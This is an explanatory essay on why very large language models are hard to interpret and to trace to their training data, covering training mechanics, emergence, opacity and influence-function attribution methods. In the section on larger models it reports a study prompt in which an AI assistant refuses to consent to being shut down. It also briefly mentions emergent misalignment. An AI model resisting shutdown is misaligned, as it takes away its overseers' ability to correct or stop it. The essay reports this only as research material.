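# Why the behaviour of very large language models is hard to explain and to trace to its training

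## What it means to explain or trace a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers make one by choosing a layout for the network, filling it with random numbers and then adjusting those numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. They can describe this procedure in detail, but they often cannot say which texts were responsible for a particular answer or what calculation inside the network led to it. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even computer scientists find it hard to say why an AI system responds to an input as it does, and why some models do so well on data that was not used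 to train them.

Two research fields work on this problem. Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour, and interpretability studies the numbers inside the network while it runs. Knowing what programmers write when they build a model, and what they leave to training, helps explain why both are hard.

### How developers make a language model

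An ordinary program follows rules that its programmers wrote. If a tax calculator gets a sum wrong, someone can step through the code, watch the variables change and find the faulty line. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) uses this traceability to distinguish the older, rule-based approach to AI from neural networks, whose behaviour is not set out in written rules.

Language models also involve plenty of ordinary code, which programmers write to define the network's layout, filter the training text, feed that text in and correct the network, and deliver replies to users. A bug in any of this code can change how the model behaves. But programmers don't write code specifically for answering questions about the Eiffel Tower.

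That ability comes mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model has to predict every token from the ones before it. Given "The Eiffel Tower opened in", the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training software looks up the token that actually follows and computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text, and the loss does not measure truth, courtesy or safety. A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, so it may follow a question with five more questions, because many web pages do.

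Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training in much the same way, but on example responses they have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, known as rollouts. A person, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer specifies what to reward but not the response itself. This training also strengthens any habit that happens to accompany high scores.

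In practice the stages can be more complicated than this outline. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with rewards for its own field. The company then trained a unified model to match the specialists' token probabilities on responses the unified model had generated itself, a technique called on-policy distillation. A reward that encouraged some turn of phrase in the coding specialist would therefore affect the unified model indirectly, and anyone tracing that phrase would have to examine the specialist as well.

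A chatbot's replies also depend on two things besides its training. The company that runs it usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation, and the model processes both together. The model then outputs only probabilities for the next token, so software draws each token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. An odd reply can therefore come from one sentence in the system prompt or from chance during sampling, even if nothing in the training was unusual.

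### One update and what it leaves behind

The numbers that training adjusts are the network's parameters, or weights. The rule for adjusting them fits on one line, and much of the difficulty of tracing starts there:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

The new weights equal the old weights minus the step size times the gradient of the loss. The step size, η, is a small number that the developers choose. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry for every weight, and each entry measures how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. For example, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient entry of 2 and a step size of 0.001 becomes 0.498. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries in one sweep from the output back to the first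 layer.

Training a model on a sentence about one tower in Paris changes almost every weight used to process that sentence, because the predicted probability is calculated from all those weights through a long chain of multiplications and additions. A small change to any of them shifts the probability slightly, so its gradient entry is rarely exactly zero. The exceptions are weights that feed parts of the network that are inactive for that text.

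Afterwards the file stores the weight as 0.498, with no record that a travel guide lowered it by 0.002, and the next text may add the 0.002 back. Usually the software doesn't even compute a separate change for each text, because it averages the gradient over a large batch of texts before it takes a step. The gradient also depends on the current weights, and hence on all the training so far, so the same travel guide would change the weight differently on the first day of training than on the last. Widely used refinements of the update rule make the effect of each text even harder to isolate. DeepSeek trained its V4 models with one called Muon, which blends each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones.

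A language model can be very large and still be easy to trace to its training text. A simple model could be a table that lists, for each word, how often every other word came next in some library. The table could have a trillion entries, too many for anyone to survey, but each entry would be a count, and a patient clerk could list the pages behind it. A neural network's parameters are harder to trace because training sets them in small steps. None of them is a count, and each depends on the order of those steps as well as on the texts.

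A developer could keep a useful log of which documents the model was trained on at each step, but it wouldn't record how each document changed the model. A full record of those changes would need one number per weight for every document, so each document would need a file the size of the model.

### A trillion weights, a few per cent at a time

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, the larger version of a model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Reading them out at one per second would take about 50,000 years. V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text, about twenty for each parameter.

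Other models are that large. The French firm Mistral trained its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It published the weights in October 2026, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists as the largest open-weight release up to July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

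All of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the design with an older and much smaller example, Mixtral 8x7B. In each layer, eight parallel sub-networks, called "experts", replace a single large block, and a small trained router picks two of them for each token. Mixtral therefore computes with about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for each token, though all 47 billion must stay in memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, or 3 per cent, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts.

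Sending each token to only some of the experts narrows the search for what produced a given output, but not by much. Training on a text does not adjust an expert that none of its tokens reached. However, one token still passes through 49 billion weights, and the next token goes to a different selection of experts. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, so they are not specialists in the everyday sense. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity number, regardless of the surrounding text.

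A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes a text, differ for every text. Researchers search the activations for features, which are directions that correspond to something people can name, such as a topic or a tone. In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, James Henry (2026), who calls himself an armchair AI researcher, describes a simple way to find one. He averages the activations over texts that contain an idea, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and treats the difference as the direction for that idea. He can then switch that direction off and see what the model does without it.

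### What people mean by "emergent"

People often call a model's behaviour emergent. In the broad sense, this means that nobody specified the behaviour and that it arises from the joint effect of many parameters. Arguments about emergence go wrong because the term also has narrower meanings, which people confuse with the broad one.

Many machine-learning papers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced that definition in 2022, and researchers still dispute how sudden such gains are. Other papers use the word for a behaviour that no training example shows, or at least one that nobody trained the model to produce. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell found it used this way for legal reasoning and reasoning by analogy.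 Philosophers and physicists tend to mean a property of a whole system that arises from its interacting parts and that no single part has. Havlík gives the example of a network that recognises cats. The ability is spread across the weights rather than held in any one neuron or layer, and it extends to pictures the network has never processed.

A behaviour can easily fit one of these meanings and not another. The ability to add three-digit numbers may appear only in large models, even though the training text contains many sums. A small model can do something that none of its training examples shows. The whole-system meaning probably fits nearly everything a neural network does, even reciting a well-known poem word for word, so saying that a behaviour fits it is true but not very informative.

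Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter standard for emergence. They say a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible, one that still predicts what the system will do while ignoring its small parts. The definition does not require the properties to appear suddenly or to surprise an observer. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones.

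They also distinguish two kinds of emergence, which matters for language models in particular. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, as in water. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model takes in large amounts of structure from a complex environment and adjusts each component individually. Impressive performance alone is little evidence of emergence in such a system, because training may in effect have programmed it in piece by piece. A sudden gain is also weak evidence, because a program missing its last control loop does nothing useful until somebody adds the loop, and nobody would call that emergence. Showing that a language model has emergent behaviour requires looking inside the network for the shorter description.

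Krakauer and colleagues' best candidate is a small network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example. A later study interpreted the supposed model of the board as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the network relies on a board model is weak.

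Havlík concludes more confidently that the abilities of these networks are genuinely emergent, as phenomena in physics or biology are. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects how a model can be explained. Emergence in Havlík's sense means that no single part of the network accounts for an ability. Emergence in the stricter sense would make the model easier to explain, because a compact account could stand in for the trillion weights. It is unclear whether large models offer much emergence of the stricter kind. Krakauer and colleagues quote a discouraging remark from researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that the mechanisms behind even simple responses could apparently only be described faithfully with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

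### What a request for an explanation can ask for

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened. The chatbot replies "1889" and adds a joke about lifts. The user wants to know why.

This may be a question about training. An answer would be a claim that, without certain texts, example responses or rewards, the model would have replied differently. For the joke, the cause might be a scoring rule that favoured playful responses. For the date, it is more likely to be thousands of pages, none of them decisive. Developers can test such a claim directly by retraining the model on altered data and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Doing so for each puzzling reply from a model of DeepSeek-V4's size would be too expensive, so attribution methods estimate the change instead.

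The question may also be about the model's computation. An answer would then describe how activations that represent the Eiffel Tower combined with others that represent a request for a year, and how the result raised the probability of "1889". Such an explanation need not refer to the training data, and researchers can test it by changing the activations and observing the output.

Or the user may be asking whether anyone could have predicted the reply. Everyone would have expected 1889. If the model had joked before, someone could perhaps have predicted a joke of some sort, but not its exact wording, if only because sampling draws the tokens at random. Someone who runs the model a thousand times and counts the jokes can predict quite well how often it will joke in the next thousand replies, but won't have explained why it jokes. Predicting the joking habit before training began would be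 far harder.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A developer can find and remove the scoring rule that led to the jokes without knowing how the network determines where a joke fits. Similarly, a researcher can find and suppress a direction for joking in the activations without knowing which data produced it. When a company reports that it has explained some behaviour, readers therefore need to know which question it answered.

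Tracing an answer to a model's training means finding the texts that contributed to it, which may differ from the texts that support it. Chatbots that can search the web often show links next to their answers, and readers easily take these for the places where the model got its information. A page that gives 1889 as the opening year supports the answer because a reader can use it to check the date, but it may not have contributed to the answer and may even have gone online after training ended. The texts that did contribute may not support the answer at all, such as a novel from which the model learned how English sentences about buildings are put together, or a quiz with the wrong year that other pages outweighed.

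If the search tool copied the page into the conversation, the page affected the reply as input, not as training, and running the model again without the page would show how much. A fact-checker needs sources that support a claim, and an ordinary text search can find those. An author who wants credit or payment for a model's abilities needs evidence that their work contributed to them. This requires evidence about the model that would have resulted from training without that work, and that model does not exist.

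### Whether a model is a black box

In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked an audience at a university event which group of people fully understands how modern AIs work. He answered that nobody does, and that AIs are black boxes. Henry, who was there to give a talk on why AI is not a black box, agreed that nobody fully understands them. He objects that the phrase "black box" combines the claim that nobody can look inside with the claim that nobody has finished understanding what is there. A customer who sends text to a company's servers and gets text back cannot look inside, but anyone who holds the weights can read the network's internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to the study of a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about its behaviour.

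The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little we can explain with a complete diagram. Havlík quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2023 that they understood exactly the mathematics of a trained network, in which each neuron does simple arithmetic, but did not understand why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see.

Philosophers and computer scientists distinguish several kinds of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls a model a black box if it is too complex for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. One of her examples is a tool courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, which appears from its documentation to be secret but not especially complex. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) draws a similar line between accidental opacity,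 which comes from secrecy, poor documentation or bad design, and opacity that belongs to the model itself, whose logic experts can inspect but not grasp. The paper also adopts the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity of training, which concerns how the data shaped the network, and opacity of representation, which concerns what its weights and activations stand for. These correspond to the questions a puzzled user might ask about a model's training and its computation.

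It recommends reducing the accidental kind of opacity and managing the other kind through institutions and oversight. Henry would resist the second recommendation. He doubts that anyone will ever understand these models perfectly, but he sees their present obscurity as a reason to build better tools.

*On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay that borrows the term "opacity" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, points out that neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps behind an output in real time, and that it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards. According to the essay, asking the chatbot does not solve this, because the model cannot observe its own underlying machinery either. If it explains why it made a joke, that explanation is another output that needs explaining.

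According to *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), people use the "black box" metaphor both to say that we do not know how a system works and to make the political criticism that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. That criticism calls for disclosure, but developers have disclosed less than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. Outsiders can read every weight of such a model and still not know what text it trained on, so they cannot investigate most questions about how its training data contributed to its behaviour.

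Some developers go further. The same report mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Researchers there can search the training text for a phrase and, with enough computing power, retrain the model without it. But they cannot inspect the weights to find out which texts shaped them.

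## Estimating which training examples changed an output

To test exactly whether one text changed a model's answer, developers would have to retrain the model without it and keep everything else the same, including the random starting weights and the order of the other texts. Statisticians call this leave-one-out retraining. If the original model gives the answer "1889" a probability of 0.90 and the retrained one gives it 0.89, the text contributed one percentage point.

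Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its training data, leaving out that document each time. Mistral took about two months to train Large 4, so doing this for ten billion documents one after another would take about 1.7 billion years. The results could still mislead, because if two pages state the same fact, removing either one alone may change nothing. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team, handles such cases by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the training data. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, a paper on a free software library for attribution, that computing this is infeasible even for tiny datasets, since every added example doubles the number of retraining runs.

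Most attribution methods work from a single trained model and are derived from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the influence function

Deleting an example is an all-or-nothing change, which is hard to analyse. The trick is to make the change very small. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set the argument out as follows. Training on N examples looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss:

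$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now let one example, z, count slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. The best weights shift a little:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right]$$

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N amounts to deleting it. At the lowest point the gradient is zero, so

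$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the rate at which the weights move:

$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here H is the Hessian, a square table with an entry for every pair of weights. Each entry measures how the slope of the average loss along one weight changes when the other weight changes. The last step brings in the behaviour, f, which could be the logarithm of the probability of "1889". By the chain rule,

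$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } f = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts that push for the rest of the data. The push moves the weights only a little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving them further would raise the loss on the other examples, but it moves them a long way in flat directions. The gradient of the behaviour measures how much the behaviour responds to the resulting shift, whether or not the example mentions the Eiffel Tower.

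The formula can be checked on a model with one weight that has to guess a single number. Suppose the training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error. The best weight is the average, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence of that example on the weight is 3. To estimate the effect of deleting the example, we multiply its influence by −1/3, giving a predicted fall of 1, to 2. The weight actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is poor because the formula treats a curve as a straight line and the deleted example is a third of the data. The approximation works well when the deleted part is small. With a thousand examples, the error would be about a thousandth of the shift.

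### The cost at a trillion weights

For a model with a trillion weights, the Hessian has 10²⁴ entries. Inverting it takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width, here about 10³⁶. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took something like 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six per active weight per token, so the inversion would take about as many operations as pretraining a hundred billion such models.

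Storing and computing the gradients is also difficult. At 16 bits per entry, one gradient for a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so the gradients of ten billion documents would take up 2 × 10²² bytes. Computing them all, even without storing them, takes about as much work as one more pass through the training text.

A researcher can reduce the computation a little by first multiplying the gradient of the behaviour by the inverse Hessian, once per question, and then comparing the result with each training gradient. But this still requires a gradient for every document as well as the inverse Hessian, so practical methods have to approximate at least one of them.

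EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, approximates the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and summarises the curvature within each layer in two much smaller tables, one computed from the activations that enter the layer and the other from the gradient signals that backpropagation sends to its outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, while the two tables have 10⁸ each. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature along each direction derived from the tables, but it still loses any connection between a layer's inputs and its gradient signals.

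Random projection shrinks each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. Gradients that were similar mostly stay similar. TRAK and LoGra both use this method, as does TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They kept 65,536 numbers per gradient, and their index of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. At that rate, ten billion documents would need about 2.4 petabytes, which a large company could store. Shortening the gradients loses detail, and with their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, accuracy was still improving with longer lists when they ran out of memory.

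TracIn leaves out the Hessian. It measures how similar the gradients of the example and the question are at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. This can catch an example that mattered early on, but it ignores how later training changed the example's effect. The Hessian does seem to matter, because when Grosse and colleagues ranked texts by gradient similarity alone, at a single checkpoint, the top results had no noticeable relationship to the question.

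### Following the training run

Another family of methods follows an example's push through all the later updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard formula for leaving an example out of the update at step s and measuring the loss ℓ on a test text at the end of training, step T:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

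The gradient on the right is that of the removed example, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Each factor in the square brackets represents one later update. An update usually shrinks the disturbance in directions where the loss curves upwards and can enlarge it where the loss curves downwards. Unlike the influence function, this formula does not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss.

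MAGIC does this calculation exactly, by running backpropagation through the whole training run as if it were one large network. SOURCE takes less computation because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each. Both need checkpoints from training, so, as Quirke and colleagues note, people who have only a model's final weights can use these methods on their own fine-tuning but not on the original pretraining.

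A few recent methods avoid the usual calculation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), for example, proposes estimates that need no Hessian. In the paper's small comparison over 400 training texts, the method's token-by-token scores differed from those of EK-FAC, probably because the two methods define a token's influence differently.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) borrows from compressive sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from a few measurements when most of the signal is zero. It assigns each training example to several overlapping subsets, using 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples in the largest case. For each subset, it fits a small adjustment to the finished model's activations that improves predictions on that subset and leaves other predictions nearly unchanged. It then applies each adjustment while the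 model processes a question and records how the answer changes. If the answer changes under the adjustments for three subsets, and only one example belongs to all three, that example is a likely influence on the answer. An algorithm considers all the subsets together and searches for a short list of examples that would account for the recorded changes.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE mainly on models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its estimates matched the results of retraining better than those of rival methods, and it ran more than twelve times faster than the best rival. STRIDE's adjustments only approximate the effect of training on a subset of the data. The method also assumes that few training examples matter to any one answer, so it would have trouble when very many examples each have a small influence.

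In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a sentence the model has written and train one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely, for ten steps each. They then compute the loss of every training text under both copies and rank the texts by the difference. This avoids computing a gradient for every training text, but each new sentence requires another pass through the whole corpus. The method assumes that influence is roughly symmetrical, so that the texts most affected by learning the sentence are also the ones that contributed most to it. The ranking also ignores the sign of the difference, so it does not separate texts that made the sentence more likely from texts that made it less likely.

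Berdoz and colleagues tested their method by removing the texts it ranked highest for four generated sentences and retraining the model from scratch. The loss on those sentences rose more than when they removed the texts ranked highest by other methods. But they used a GPT-2-style model trained on two million tokens of literature.

### What researchers found in larger models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues became the first to apply influence functions to language models with more than 810 million parameters. They compared four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and searched at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens each, which was only a fraction of the pretraining text.

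The most consistent pattern was that influence became more abstract as the models grew. One example was a school maths problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. An influential text for the smallest model was a court document about the clips on a lift, while one for the largest added up the friends of four girls to find an average. In another example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The smallest model's influential texts included a news item about an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing". The largest model's included a scene from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal talks to a crew about to leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst.

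These results make it less likely that the large model was stitching together copied phrases. They do not fully explain the assistant's answers, because Grosse and colleagues examined only pretrained models, while the assistant was larger and had also gone through post-training. They also used only some of each network's layers, and they may have missed the most influential texts because they searched only part of the corpus. One finding does not fit very well with abstract understanding. A training text had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer, and the influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed.

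Chang and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens of their 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, to compare TrackStar with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. TrackStar's top ten results included at least one such passage for 51.5 per cent of the facts.

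But the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model than BM25's. Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rise was 2.11 per cent for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 per cent for BM25's. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than even sentences known to state the fact.

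Some of the influential passages that did not state the fact were still understandable. When the question was about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. When it was about the city where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was the biography of a professor with the same first name, which suggests that the model guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Others look like noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and nineties nostalgia. The extra-step test also has a limit, because training a finished model on a passage once more may change the model even if the passage did not matter the first time.

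By late 2026, published attribution work had been applied to models of at least 52 billion parameters, using samples of the training text. It had also covered at least one complete corpus of 160 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about thirty times as many parameters as the largest of those models, and its training text is about two hundred times as long as that corpus. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues retrained their large models to check their estimates.

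### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers can retrain small models hundreds of times to check influence estimates, and they usually report the result as a linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they pick many random subsets of the training data and add up the influence scores of the examples in each one to predict how much the loss on some test text will change if that subset is missing. Then they retrain without each subset and compare the ranking of the subsets by predicted change with the ranking by actual change. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and a score near 0 means the predictions were no better than chance.

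Quirke and colleagues computed this score for four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test texts and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The two lowest-scoring methods are the ones researchers have used on the largest models and corpora. A method that scores about 0.2 provides some information, but only weak evidence that a particular document caused a particular answer. Larger models might behave differently.

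Despite its promising score, MAGIC breaks down on a full pretraining run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. On the smaller model, the quantity MAGIC carries back through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step. After 30,518 steps, 45 per cent of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, the scores were finite but hardly better than chance, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.17 and 0.22.

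The method worked very well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps and attributed only those steps. The scores were 0.86 or higher in all four stretches. A developer might therefore learn which texts mattered during a hundred steps, but pretraining takes many thousands, and these measurements don't show how to combine results from short stretches.

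Influence methods can also be tested by checking whether the texts they rank highest are related to the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences containing a certain grammatical feature. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence methods pointed to the removed sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten results contained the feature. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, while keyword search found them perfectly. Many of the other results were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

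Training examples that supported facts were harder to find. At most 35 per cent of the top results mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. But this experiment was less conclusive, because removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the model's accuracy by less than four percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ruis and colleagues on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

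### Why the estimates and retraining disagree

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network, because many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well and developers normally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts. The first is that retraining starts from random weights and may end with quite different ones, while the influence function describes a small move from the current weights. The second comes from damping, a constant that researchers add to the Hessian so that it has an inverse, which also keeps the weights close to their current values. The third is that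 training was unfinished, so some of the difference between two models would come from further training rather than from the missing example. The fourth is the straight-line approximation, and the fifth is error in computing the inverse. In tests on several kinds of small network, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if it had to fit one example slightly less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they are now. Influence estimates matched this quantity closely even where they failed to predict the results of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, similarly interprets its scores as the response to giving a sentence more emphasis.

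This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help a novelist who wants credit for a model's abilities, because her claim is about a model trained without her book. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the quantity Bae and colleagues proposed, but acknowledge that they did not test how well that quantity captures what happens in training. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a network. Adding up individual scores also tends to underestimate the effect of removing a whole group of examples, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field.

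Retraining is not a fixed standard either, because training twice on the same data can produce different models when the starting weights and the grouping of examples into batches are random (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*). If removing a document changes an answer by less than the difference between two ordinary runs, a single retraining cannot detect the effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose predicting how a change in the data would affect the distribution of models that training could produce. They also show that influence functions follow from this approach without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point, which gives defenders of influence functions a better theoretical basis than the original derivation.

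Randomness in training also affects the scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent results when the order of the training data changed. One example got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in language models. When they scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or update rule, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Over a short stretch of a single run, however, the rankings accurately predicted the results of retraining.

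How much this matters depends on the purpose. A score that holds for only one training run may be enough to investigate an answer from the model that run produced. Someone choosing data for the next model needs scores that carry over to it, and scores for single texts apparently do not.

Some of the error comes from assuming the wrong update rule. Deng and colleagues found that methods that follow the training run usually assume the simplest rule, while most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation with retraining from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at a moderate step size. For a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the smallest step size tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation,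 which gets worse with larger steps and longer runs. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, another update rule, so these methods would need a different correction to attribute V4's behaviour.

Most chatbots go through several stages of training, and an earlier stage can affect what the model learns in a later one. Lee and colleagues trained some models on computer code and others on ordinary web text, then gave both groups the same arithmetic training. The models trained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the others solved 26. Influence scores for the arithmetic stage agreed almost perfectly with the results of retraining for both groups, but they could not identify which code had helped because they covered only the arithmetic texts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material, changing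 one example can also change the data that come later.

### What a ranking is good for

Researchers who use these methods often say they don't need to know the exact size of each example's effect. To find mislabelled or harmful examples in a large dataset, they only need the worst ones to rank near the top of the list. The linear datamodeling score measures only whether predictions are in the right order, so a method could score perfectly and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

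Good evidence supports this reply in some settings. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biological hazards and used MAGIC to score every token by how much it helped on a test of that knowledge. When they retrained the model without the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10 per cent at random. They also report that Jaburi and colleagues used attribution in 2025 to filter out data that had caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

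Scores for whole categories of text may be more dependable than scores for single texts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, worked examples and simple sums were two to two and a half times as common among the highest-scoring blocks of text as in the corpus. This held across runs, even though the rankings of individual blocks did not. Both categories were just as common among the most harmful blocks, so Lee and colleagues had to delete each one and retrain the model to find out whether it helped overall. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of the difference.

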